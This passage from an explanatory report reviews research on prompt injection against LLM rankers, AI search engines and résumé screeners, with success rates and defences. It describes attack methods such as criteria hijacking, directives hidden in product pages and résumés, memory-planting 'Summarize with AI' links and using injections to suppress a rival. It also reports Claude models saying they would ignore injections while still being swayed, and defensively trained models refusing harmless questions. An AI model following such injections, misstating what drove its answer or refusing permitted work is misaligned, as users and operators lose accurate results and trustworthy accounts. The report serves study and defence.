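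All of these figures measure damage to the ranking rather than the promotion of a particular passage. The attacker would have to control every irrelevant candidate and know which ones the assessors would grade as irrelevant, but the candidates for a real query come from many sites. Yin and colleagues say that these conditions are unlikely in practice. The injected passages also compete with one another for first place, so the test doesn't measure how far any one of them would rise.

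A single page can do much less damage. If the top ten results are all equally relevant and one irrelevant page takes first place, pushing out the tenth result, nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. Even if only one result is relevant, the score falls no further than 0.63. A drop from 0.743 to 0.074 requires irrelevant pages to fill most of the top ten. In the web-page test described earlier, Qian and colleagues injected one page out of ten, and Llama-3-8B moved it up by two to five places on average.

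### Higher attack success with a smaller loss

The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In Yin and colleagues' tests, injected passages won more often on DBpedia, the set of short entity descriptions, than on the 2019 TREC set, yet nDCG@10 fell less on DBpedia. They attribute this to better-performing models losing more under attack. But the same models ranked both sets, so that explanation holds only if they rank DBpedia less well to begin with.

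If they do, it is because an attack cannot lower a ranking's score by more than its clean value. If an attack lowers nDCG@10 to 0.10 on two test sets, the loss is 0.60 on the set with a clean score of 0.70 but only 0.35 on the set with a clean score of 0.45, even if the attack succeeded more often on the second set.

The success rate also counts every win equally. An injected grade-1 passage that beats a grade-2 passage counts as much as a grade-0 passage that beats a grade-3 one, but the first swap lowers ranking quality much less. In the full-ranking test, only grade-0 passages carry the injection, so a dataset with fewer grade-0 candidates has fewer injected passages. The comparison between DBpedia and TREC does not separate these causes.

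### Through retriever, reranker and generator

In all the tests above, the edited passages were already among the candidates. But an edit also changes the text that the first-stage retriever searches, and a page that the retriever drops never reaches the ranker. The same four researchers tested this with a full product-search pipeline in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, published in May 2026.

The pipeline has three stages. A retriever, either BM25 or a dense retriever that compares meanings, selects ten Amazon products. Qwen3-8B then reranks them with the RankGPT prompt, and the top five go to a generator, also Qwen3-8B, which recommends three. The researchers used 200 queries for each retriever. For each query, they edited the description of the product that the reranker had put last, rebuilt the search index and reran the whole pipeline. Without the edit, this product would not have reached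 the generator, so any recommendation of it counts as a gain.

The researchers compared seven attacks from earlier studies. For the gradient attacks, they optimised the text on Qwen3-8B itself, which should have favoured the attacker. The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over the two retrievers. For the last column, they skipped the new retrieval step and put the edited product back in its old place on the list.

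| Added text | Retrieved | In the generator's five | Recommended | Recommended, retrieval skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria hijacking (Qian and colleagues) | 59 | 21 | 15 | 44 |
| Written argument (Jin and colleagues) | 95 | 68 | 54 | 50 |
| Written review (Jin and colleagues) | 92 | 61 | 47 | 55 |
| Text revised by a second model (Pfrommer and colleagues) | 88 | 43 | 40 | 57 |
| StealthRank (Tang and colleagues) | 77 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
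| RAF (Xing and colleagues) | 77 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient string (Kumar and Lakkaraju) | 71 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Retrieval dropped about 40% of the product pages edited for criteria hijacking, and the attack's final success rate was 14.7%. The injected instructions contain no words from the query and make the description longer, so the part that matches the query counts for less. BM25 dropped half of the edited pages, and the dense retriever dropped a third.

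Retrieval explains only part of the fall. With retrieval skipped, 69% of the injected products reached the generator's five. If the same share of the retrieved products had done so, the figure for the full pipeline would have been 41% (0.59 × 0.69), but it was 21%. The product's position in the prompt may account for the rest. The researchers kept the product in tenth place when they skipped retrieval, whereas a new retrieval can put it in any position. The reranker put the product in the top three in 66% of cases from tenth place, compared with 31% from sixth.

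**An argument written by a language model** did much better because it repeats the query several times, which raises its retrieval score. It was the only one of the four effective attacks that succeeded more often in the full pipeline (53.5%) than with retrieval skipped (49.5%). Text from Pfrommer and colleagues' method passed the retriever almost as often, but the reranker frequently placed it sixth to tenth, too low to be included in the generator's input.

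**The gradient attacks** succeeded in 2% of cases or less in the full pipeline. They did no better when the edited products went straight to the generator in tenth place, with no retriever or reranker in between. The generator then recommended them in only 1% to 2% of cases, so the earlier stages explain little of the failure, although the researchers describe the attacks as collapsing before they reach the generator. The original studies reported far better results on their own product lists, so these attacks may not carry over well to a new model and longer descriptions.

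Adding a reranker can also help an attacker. With the candidates held fixed, it raised the share of recommended products by an average of 16.5 percentage points, because the reranker moved them up before the generator read the list. Passing only the top five to the generator then reduced that gain by 4.6 points.

The researchers conclude that earlier tests greatly overstated the threat, which is right for products that start in tenth place. For those products, the seven attacks had an average success rate of 30% when retrieval was skipped and 23% in the full pipeline. The researchers also attacked the product in sixth place, the first that the generator does not see, and the average was 33% in both settings. From sixth place, the written argument succeeded in 69.5% of cases and criteria hijacking in 29%. A seller who is already close to the cut-off therefore has much more to gain from an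 attack, and retrieval does little to reduce its success.

The study used a single model with 8 billion parameters as both reranker and generator. The researchers chose it partly because it was known to be easy to manipulate. The same model also wrote the arguments and reviews, so it may have been judging text that suited it unusually well. All the queries were product searches, and the model saw only titles and bullet points. Real shops also have ratings and sales figures, which a seller cannot change by editing a description. The pipeline had no filter for injected text.

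### When several candidates inject

If a trick works for one seller, others can use it too. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when attackers compete. They asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. Some résumés contained one added sentence, either claiming that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified or telling the model to rate the candidate above all the others whatever the résumé contained. The researchers randomized the order of the résumés in each round.

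In the simplest case, all ten candidates had five years of experience and one of them injected.

| Model | Added sentence | Average gain in places | Share of trials with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claim | 4.2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Directive | 4.1 | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claim | 0.6 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Directive | 2.4 | 60% |

The DeepSeek results are close to the maximum. Ten candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so a sentence that always put its candidate first would gain 4.5 places on average. A candidate who was already first could not gain, which caps the success rate at 90%. The two figures for GPT-4o-mini and the claim are hard to reconcile. Only 7.4% of trials produced gains, so an average gain of 0.638 places means that nearly every success moved a résumé from last place to first.

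Claims and directives worked equally well on DeepSeek, but the claim had little effect on GPT-4o-mini. *SIREN*, the study of Claude models described earlier, found that claims worked better than directives. But its attacker could invent detailed evidence, which may affect a model's ranking more than one sentence of praise.

As more candidates injected, the gains on DeepSeek shrank, and they were close to zero once about eight of the ten did so. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern with directives. Much of this is arithmetic. If k of the ten inject and all k move ahead of the rest, their average rank is (k + 1)/2, so their average gain is

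5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2.

This comes to 4.5 places for one candidate, 2.5 for five and 0 for ten. Ten candidates cannot all move up, even if the model follows every injection.

Arithmetic explains only part of the fall. If eight injected résumés always moved ahead of the other two, two thirds of the eight would still rise by at least one place, but Baxi and colleagues report success rates near zero with eight injected résumés. The model apparently gives the injected sentence less weight when most résumés contain it.

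Candidates may also still have reason to inject even as the gain shrinks. Under the same assumption that injected résumés always move ahead, someone who abstains while k rivals inject has an average rank of (11 + k)/2. Joining them would give the candidate an average rank of (k + 2)/2, which is 4.5 places better for any k. If most candidates injected, their advantages over one another would cancel out, and the few who abstained would rank lower. The pressure to join would be weaker if the model did start to ignore the injected sentence.

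In a second set of tests by Baxi and colleagues, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. When less experienced candidates injected the directive on DeepSeek, they rose by 6.5 places on average and gained in 93% of trials. If the clean ranking puts the five more experienced candidates first, a less experienced candidate can rise at most four places without passing one of them. This suggests that the directive usually moved them above a more experienced candidate, although Baxi and colleagues conclude that injection can "occasionally" do so. With the claim, the average rise was 3.0 places on DeepSeek and about zero on GPT-4o-mini.

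The résumés were synthetic, shared one template and differed in quality only by years of experience. A real recruiter has more information to work with, so a single sentence might matter less. The tests also measured only the ranking and did not include a human who reads the shortlist.

### A prisoner's dilemma among sellers

The number of ranks is fixed, so when every candidate uses prompt injection, the average rank stays the same. In an AI search engine, sellers can end up worse off on average, because the engine does not have to recommend anyone. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed this on two commercial systems, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*.

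They published 50 web pages about invented products on their own site and asked the engines to find and recommend some of these products. When two comparable cameras competed and neither page had an injection, Bing recommended both every time. With an injection on one page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Because Bing had already recommended the first camera every time, the attack worked entirely by reducing recommendations of its rival. Invented cameras also competed against brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras in 34.0% of cases without an injection and in 59.4% with one, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras.

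Nestaas and colleagues then varied how many of four competing products' pages carried an injection. A seller did better by attacking, no matter how many rivals also attacked. But when all four attacked, each product was recommended less often than when none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Claude 3 Opus, which they accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several injections.

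The same happened when a model chose between software tools based on their descriptions. Claude 3 Opus normally preferred a news tool that drew on several sources. Manipulating one description could make it choose a single broadcaster's tool instead, but when several descriptions were manipulated, it went back to the multi-source tool or chose none.

An injection on one page can promote another. Nestaas and colleagues put text on one news page that promoted a different outlet and told Bing to leave out other outlets. This worked in at most 25% of trials, most often when Bing read the page containing the injection last. In 80% of the successful trials, Bing's answer did not mention the page containing the injection, so a reader could not have traced the influence. A company could use this method to promote itself from a page it does not appear to own, or to suppress a competitor.

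The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers told the engines which site to search. To address this, they added a footnote to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-hosting site that already ranked well for the laboratory's name. The footnote described the page as the only reliable source about them. They then asked an ordinary question about the laboratory. In all 23 trials where a model on Perplexity read the page, the answer repeated the claim, and Bing gave a similar answer in all five of its trials. However, there was little competition for this query, and the page did belong to the laboratory.

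The researchers also checked which pages Bing Copilot reads when it answers questions on popular topics. In half of the searches, at least one of these pages ranked below tenth place in Bing's own index. A page can therefore influence the answer without ranking in the top ten, which makes the retrieval step easier to pass than in the product pipeline, where only ten items went through. These tests date from early 2024, and Microsoft told the researchers that it was adding protections, so the success rates probably don't describe the current products.

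Sellers also meet more than once. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models two competitors who choose in each round, without end, whether to attack. In the standard theory of such repeated games, restraint can last if both sides care enough about the future. Suppose a seller gets 50 visitors a day when neither attacks, 80 when it alone attacks and 30 when both do. If a single attack ends the truce for good, attacking gains 30 visitors on the first day and loses 20 on every day after that. Restraint pays if the seller values each day at no less than

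(80 − 50)/(80 − 30) = 0.6

times the day before. Most businesses would easily meet that condition. But the argument needs two sellers who can see what the other is doing. On the open web there are many, new ones keep arriving, and injected text is often invisible to visitors, so a truce would be hard to keep.

### Injections on the open web

Site owners already publish text of this kind, though most of it has nothing to do with ranking. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, and added results from two services that scan internet servers. Of the 31,206 matches, 15,387 were genuine injections, found on 11,722 pages. Most of the others were harmless uses of the same phrases, such as tutorials and articles about prompt injection. In the crawl alone, about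 eight pages in a million contained an injection.

More than half of the injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually with requests for random output, and many others were meant to protect content from copying or to expose bots. Only 1,521, about 10%, were meant to improve how a model presents something. Khodayari and colleagues divide these by purpose, and an injection can have more than one purpose.

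| Purpose | Injections | Hosts | Does it involve ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 35 | Yes, if the model compares it with others |
| Make the model cite a source | 542 | 2 | Yes, as a choice between sources |
| Obtain a positive review | 502 | 85 | Not directly, since the model judges one item |
| Insert links to a site | 346 | 10 | Only through its effect on ordinary search |
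| Promote a job candidate | 48 | 23 | Yes |

A few site owners account for much of this. One website used the same citation text on 540 pages. The number of hosts, which is small, is therefore a better guide than the number of pages to how many people are trying to manipulate rankings.

The true number is certainly higher, because the search could find only known phrases, most of them in English. It would also have missed nearly all text that contains claims but no instructions, such as invented reviews and ready-made rankings. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections directly override the model's task, but they had searched for phrases that do that.

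They also tested whether the injections work. Thirteen models summarised 100 of the pages, each provided in four formats, and followed the injected text in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the models read plain text, and 8% for small models. It was lower when the models were given the page's code, partly because the code was sometimes too long for them to process. Because the task was summarising, these figures do not show how often the promotional injections would change a ranking. About half of the 15,387 injections were in response headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, so a ranker given only the page's text would not receive them.

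Many of the injections are long-lived. The researchers found archived copies of some of the pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. Injections may also be spreading. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google scan that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google had the same trouble with false matches from research papers and security articles. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one of Google's categories of malicious injection is search engine manipulation, which is the closest to the attacks in the laboratory studies.

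The clearest commercial case uses a different method. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt the company wrote into the link. The prompt includes a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

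The aim is to influence rankings by making the assistant favour the company when a user later asks for recommendations. But the instruction enters through the assistant's memory rather than through a candidate passage, so it does not have to get past a retriever or match the user's query, and a defence that checks only retrieved pages would miss it. It could also affect every later conversation in which the company is an option. However, the count covers attempts, which succeed only if the assistant stores the instruction and later acts on it.

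## Are stronger models more exposed?

Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are more vulnerable to their injections. Criteria hijacking succeeded in over 99% of trials on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini under all three ranking schemes, but in only 3% of pairwise trials on Qwen3-1.7B. They attributed both attacks to the way models follow instructions, which suggests that a model that follows its operator's instructions more reliably is also more likely to follow an attacker's.

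"Stronger" can mean that a model has more parameters, ranks clean passages better, follows instructions more accurately, or has had newer training that includes resistance to injection. The first three tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. An injection succeeds only if the model treats it as an instruction to follow and can carry it out. Greater ability helps the model carry it out, but training against injection may reduce exposure by making the model less likely to obey.

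### Size within a model family

Models in the same family share an architecture and much of their training, so comparing them is the fairest way to see the effect of size. The table shows attack success rates (%) from Yin and colleagues' reproduction on the 2019 TREC set, with the injection at the end of the passage.

| Model | Objective, pairwise | Objective, setwise | Criteria, pairwise | Criteria, setwise | Criteria, listwise |
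|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9 | 75.5 | 75.3 | 36.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6 | 73.0 | 3.3 | 70.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 87.2 | 8.0 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0 | 88.9 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2 | 56.0 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
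| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 94.9 | 70.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |

Most columns support the claim, and listwise criteria hijacking succeeds more often with every increase in size. But the increase is abrupt. The pairwise rate for criteria hijacking jumps from 8% on Qwen3-8B to 98% on Qwen3-14B, and above that size nearly every rate is close to its ceiling. The tests therefore distinguish models of up to 8 billion parameters from those of 12 billion or more, but give little information about whether a model with 70 billion parameters is more exposed than one with 14 billion.

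Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the table, does not fit the pattern. Objective hijacking succeeded on it in 99.9% of pairwise trials, more often than on any larger Qwen3 model. Finding a marker and naming a letter is apparently easy enough for a model of any size in this family. Criteria hijacking is harder to explain, since its pairwise success rate falls from 75% at 0.6 billion parameters to 3% at 1.7 billion before rising again.

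Gemma-3-27B is another exception. Pairwise criteria hijacking succeeded on it in 71% of trials, compared with 92% for Gemma-3-12B. On the 2020 data the rates were 65% and 85%, and the original study found almost identical figures for both years, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In listwise ranking, however, the larger model was more exposed.

### The web-page test points the other way

Qian and colleagues' own test on Google results, described earlier, contradicts their conclusion. Averaged over the eleven versions of the prompt, the injected page rose 3.5 places with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 with Llama-3-70B. The larger model moved the page less under every version.

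This evidence is weak because it comes from very few queries. The paper lists ten, but the averages for Llama-3-70B are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they come from only eight. So the two models may not have ranked passages for the same queries.

In the same paper's full-ranking test, where every irrelevant candidate carried an injection, the 70B model lost more nDCG@10 than the 8B model on both TREC sets. It also ended with the lower score, so its higher starting score does not fully explain the larger loss. The number of injected passages may matter. When most candidates carry the injection, a model that follows it slightly more often can fill its top ten with injected passages, whereas the web test tracked only one page. The web test also used raw text from real sites rather than short TREC passages.

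### Models that rank too badly to be manipulated

The low rates for Gemma-3-1B make the effect of size look larger than it is. Suppose a ranker answers "A" whatever the two passages contain. The researchers then inject passage B, because the ranker did not choose it, and the ranker answers "A" again. Its attack success rate is 0%, although it did nothing to resist the injection.

Gemma-3-1B behaves somewhat like this. Under objective hijacking, it chose the injected passage in 16% of pairs and 8% of sets of four, well below the 50% and 25% expected from picking at random. Its ranking of clean passages was also far worse than the BM25 order it started from, so an operator would get better results without it.

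Even without Gemma-3-1B, the attack success rate in the Gemma family rises clearly from 4 to 12 billion parameters. A low rate is weak evidence of robustness unless the model can also rank passages well. Poor ranking doesn't guarantee a low rate, however, since Qwen3-0.6B barely improved on BM25 (an nDCG@10 of 0.550 against 0.506) and was still very easy to manipulate.

### Better rankers and larger losses

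Yin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models lose more ranking quality under attack. In their figures, the correlation between a model's clean nDCG@10 and the amount it lost is 0.82 when Gemma-3-1B and the two Flan-T5 models are excluded.

Part of that correlation is expected, because a model with a higher clean score can drop further. The correlation between the clean score and the score under attack avoids this problem, and it is −0.48. Better rankers therefore tended to score lower under attack, but with only twelve models this could be chance.

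Ranking quality alone is a poor guide to how exposed a model is to attack. Flan-T5-XL and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 0.695 on clean passages, but under attack Llama-3.1-8B fell to an average of 0.285, while Flan-T5-XL was nearly unchanged at 0.699.

### Why Flan-T5 resists the injections

Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the whole prompt, where each token can use information from the tokens before and after it, and its decoder then generates the answer. Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama are decoder-only models, in which each token can use information only from the text before it.

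Across eight pairwise and setwise tests, with injections at the front and back of the passage, the average attack success rate was 3.2% for the Flan-T5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and 3.3% for the one with 3 billion. The averages on the same tests were 70% for Qwen3-0.6B, 56% for Qwen3-1.7B and 46% for Gemma-3-4B.

Neither Flan-T5 model could produce a valid list, even from clean passages. Yin and colleagues report these listwise results as 0% but exclude them from the Flan-T5 averages, so the zeros don't explain why those averages are low. The averages for the decoder-only models do include listwise tests, where rates were mostly lower than in the other tests. The published comparison therefore understates the gap between Flan-T5 and the decoder-only models.

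Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions reduces recency bias, the tendency of decoder-only models to give more weight to text near the end of a prompt. If this were the main reason, injections on decoder-only models should work much less well at the front of a passage than at the end. But objective hijacking at the front still succeeded in over 99% of pairwise trials on the two smallest Qwen3 models. Another possible reason is that Flan-T5 learned to notice out-of-place text because its early training involved filling in missing stretches of text, but no experiment has tested this.

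Architecture is only one of several differences between these models. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, and its instruction training consisted largely of language tasks with short answers. Qwen3 and Gemma-3 are newer models trained for chat, and the injections are worded as instructions to an assistant. Flan-T5 may not treat such text as an instruction. It also failed to write a list in the requested format, which suggests that it follows unfamiliar instructions poorly. Poor instruction following could therefore explain its resistance at least as well as its architecture could.

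Flan-T5-XL's resistance to instructions does not extend to every kind of added text. When the model scored summaries separately, adding Raina and colleagues' optimised four-word phrases to a summary almost always ranked it first. An operator who chose the model for that resistance would still have to worry about optimised text.

Training a decoder-only model on Flan-T5's tasks, and an encoder-decoder model on modern chat data, would help separate the effects of architecture and training. Attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate on the two Flan-T5 sizes tested, but both are small, so the results do not show how vulnerable a much larger encoder-decoder model would be.

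### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its average attack success rate was 85%, close to the 84% for Qwen3-32B and far above the rates for the small models, so using fewer parameters per token evidently did not protect it.

The two models have similar averages but do not always behave alike. With criteria hijacking at the end of the passage, the listwise rate was 70% for the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 97% for Qwen3-32B. In the full-ranking test, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 0.588 of its nDCG@10, the largest loss of any model.

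### Instruction following as the cause

Neither research team measured how well each model follows instructions, so the proposed reason remains untested. As a control, the researchers could use the operator's own prompt to tell the model to treat passages with a certain marker as the most relevant, and record how often it did so. This would distinguish models that can't carry out the instruction from models that can but ignore it when it appears inside a passage. Qwen3-1.7B's 3% under pairwise criteria hijacking could reflect either inability or resistance to the injection.

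### An injection that lowers the product's rank

Paeng (2026) found in *The Injection Paradox* that, with some Claude models, an injection can also harm the product it is supposed to promote. Each model received 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds, mostly blog posts, and had to recommend two products. The target was the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product with competitive specifications. Without the documents, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended it in 100 attempts.

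Four of the 40 documents were about this product, and Paeng edited one of them, a blog review. One version added only claims, such as an emotional account of using the product and an unfounded statement that it was the best. Another added only an injection, which repeated an order to recommend the product in three places and made the review about 10% longer. A combined version added the claims, the injection and a sensational opening, and was three times as long as the original.

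The table gives the percentage of trials in which the target was among the two recommended products.

| Model | Trials per version | Original | Claims | Injection | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 17 | 24 | 40 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 14 | 37 | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26 | 70 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 54 | 66 | 8 | 0 |

The injection more than doubled the product's rate on GPT-4o-mini but cut it from 54% to 8% on Opus. The rate also fell on Sonnet, but that result is less certain because it would probably not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The injection alone hardly changed the rate on Haiku.

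Claims alone raised the product's rate on Sonnet to 70%, but adding an order to them brought it down to 2%. An attacker who adds an order to persuasive text can therefore lose everything the persuasion gained. Claims alone raised the rate on all three Claude models, though the increase on Opus could be due to chance. This agrees with *SIREN*, in which claims promoted businesses more than directives did on two other Claude models.

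None of the Claude models refused to answer. They recommended better-known products instead, mostly Apple's AirPods Pro 3, Samsung's Galaxy Buds3 Pro and Sony's WF-1000XM6. A shopper would have seen no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Paeng also tested three newer GPT models, but reported no results for the injection alone. The claims alone raised the product's rate on all three. With both the injection and the extra text, the rate rose from 24% to 82% on GPT-5.4, from 44% to 98% on GPT-5-mini and from 32% to 100% on GPT-5-nano. The extra text may have contributed to these increases, since it was relevant to the product. It does not explain the fall on Claude, because the rate was slightly above the original on both Opus (66%) and Sonnet (40%) when Paeng replaced the review with a similarly long combination of genuine Edifier reviews.

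The injection moved Opus's recommendation rate by 46 percentage points, twice the change on GPT-4o-mini. Opus would still appear highly robust under an attack success rate that counts only promotion, because the injection did not help its author. An operator who wants a ranking based on the products should measure unwanted changes in both directions.

### Damage beyond the edited page

Including the manipulated review was worse for the Edifier earbuds than having no review in its place. To measure the effect of the other three documents about the earbuds, Paeng replaced the review with one of a Sennheiser product. Opus then recommended the earbuds in 28% of trials, but it never recommended them when the combined version of the edited review was present. If Opus had merely ignored the edited review, the other three documents should still have counted in the earbuds' favour.

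The evidence for this is clear only for Opus. Sonnet recommended the product in 8% of trials without the review and 2% with the combined version, a difference of three trials. With the injection alone, the rate was also 8%, as it would be if Sonnet ignored the review.

Paeng calls the effect brand-level suppression and suggests that the model loses trust in the whole brand. But the four documents were about a single product, so the experiment does not show whether the effect extends to other Edifier products. Paeng also acknowledges that the model may be reacting to repeated words rather than to the brand.

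The distrust did not spread to every document. When Paeng put an injection in a page about Apple's earbuds, the rate for Edifier on Opus fell only from 54% to 46%, which could be chance.

Tests on two other products gave weaker results. With the combined edits to one of eight Apple documents, Opus recommended the AirPods in 42% of trials, down from 76%. Its rate for Samsung fell from 34% to 20%, but that drop was not statistically significant. Sonnet's rate did not change significantly for either product, and for Samsung it rose. A product with more unedited documents or a better-known name may be harder to suppress.

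### Warnings that did not restore the baseline

Paeng then changed the operator's prompt to see whether Opus and Sonnet would judge the product normally despite the injection. The table shows the percentage of trials in which they recommended the product.

| Addition to the operator's prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None, original documents | 54 | 26 |
| None, with injection | 8 | 8 |
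| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12 | 2 |
| Specific warning about injections | 20 | 6 |
| Injection warning and a list of product criteria | 34 | 6 |
| Product criteria only | 36 | 22 |
| Worked example of ignoring an injection | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 6 | 0 |
| Reasoning with a check for injections | 4 | 0 |

The criteria were noise cancelling, battery life, audio codec, water resistance and price. Giving the model these criteria helped more than warning it about injection, and on Sonnet the warning seemed to cancel most of the benefit of the criteria.

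Paeng concludes that nothing restored the baseline. On Sonnet, however, the difference between 22% and 26% is two trials out of 50, too few to show that any suppression remained. Paeng also did not test the criteria on documents without an injection. The criteria might raise the rate for these earbuds even without an injection, since their specifications are competitive. If so, 54% and 26% are the wrong baselines, and the recovery is smaller than it looks.

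With the injection check, both models detected the injection every time, and in 96% of trials they wrote that they would ignore it and treat the product fairly. Yet Opus recommended the product in only 4% of trials and Sonnet in none, whereas Opus recommended it in 72% when it reasoned about the original documents without the check. A model's statement that it will ignore an injection is therefore poor evidence that it has done so.

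### Use against a competitor

Anyone who can get an injected page into the search results might use this effect to suppress a rival. The page would appear to promote the rival's product while making the model less likely to recommend it. The attacker might not need access to the rival's website, since the edited document in Paeng's experiment was a blog review. The rival would also have trouble finding the cause, because its own pages would be unchanged.

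Paeng presents the reverse attack as a technical possibility. The attacker would need to know which model the system uses, because the injection that cut the target's rate on Opus raised it on GPT-4o-mini. On the wrong system, the attack would promote the competitor. The experiment also put all 40 documents directly into the prompt, while a real attacker would need a retriever, and perhaps a reranker, to select the page.

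The study also covers only one type of product and one language. Every trial for a given version used the same documents in a different order, so 50 trials measure how consistent a model is on that collection, not how often the effect would occur across products.

Paeng attributes the suppression in Sonnet and Opus to safety training, but this is only a hypothesis. The GPT models also had safety training, and Haiku, which is from the same family as Sonnet and Opus, didn't show the same suppression. Comparing one model before and after safety training would be a better test. The injection also combined three orders, so the results don't show whether one alone would have had the same effect.

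### Newer training against injections

Developers now train models to resist injected instructions. OpenAI rewards an automated attacker, GPT-Red, for finding text that makes a model disobey higher-priority instructions, then trains new models on those attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), a technique that imitates a model's reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

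OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another large improvement. In tests where instructions arrived in outside content, 0.21% of attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is the more capable model, so greater capability does not have to bring greater exposure. But OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach for both the training and the internal tests, so attacks of a different kind might succeed more often.

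Within one generation, stronger models may still be slightly more exposed. TechRepublic reports that attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, a smaller model. These differences are much smaller than the change between generations. An older OpenAI test is too easy to show any difference, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists a perfect score for Sol and 99.8% for the earlier GPT-5.3 Instant.

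Anthropic's results also vary between tests. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust to injections than Sonnet 4.6. It reported that its larger model, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan but scored between two earlier models on safety tests for coding and computer use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections.

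The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in Paeng's study, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

### Agents are not rankers

All these developer figures are for agents, and for models released before the current GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. An attack on an agent typically succeeds when it makes the agent do something the user did not ask for, such as sending private data to a stranger. An attack on a ranker only has to change which passage it names. Training a model to refuse unauthorised actions may not prevent this, because the operator asked the ranker to name a passage and any passage it names is a permitted answer.

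The prompts differ too. Agents usually receive outside content labelled as tool output, which they are trained to give little authority. The RankGPT prompt puts passages in user messages, which normally carry more authority. A model that resists an instruction in tool output might follow the same instruction in a ranking prompt.

Resistance to instructions would in any case leave a ranker open to false claims, which contain none.

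## What reduces the attack and what each defence costs

An operator can train the ranker to give page text less authority, mark that text in the prompt, filter it, keep suspicious pages out, or change how the system builds its ranking. Researchers developed most of these defences for assistants and agents, and have tested only some of them on rankers.

### Training the model

StruQ, a training method, uses reserved delimiters to separate an instruction field from a data field and teaches the model to follow only the instructions in the first. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a desirable response over an undesirable one to the same prompt. Instruction-hierarchy training ranks the operator's system message above the user's message, and both above outside content. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for this kind of training.

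An operator who uses the RankGPT prompt would benefit from the instruction hierarchy only after moving the passages out of the user messages and into a part of the prompt with less authority. Even then, protection is incomplete. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the hierarchy as brittle in recent tests of proprietary models, although the newest models do much better in their developers' own tests.

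Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, measured the harm defences do when a prompt contains no attack. They put two unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, into one prompt. The table shows the results for Llama 3 in per cent.

| Training | First question refused | Second question refused | First answered correctly | Second answered correctly |
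|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 55.0 | 29.5 |

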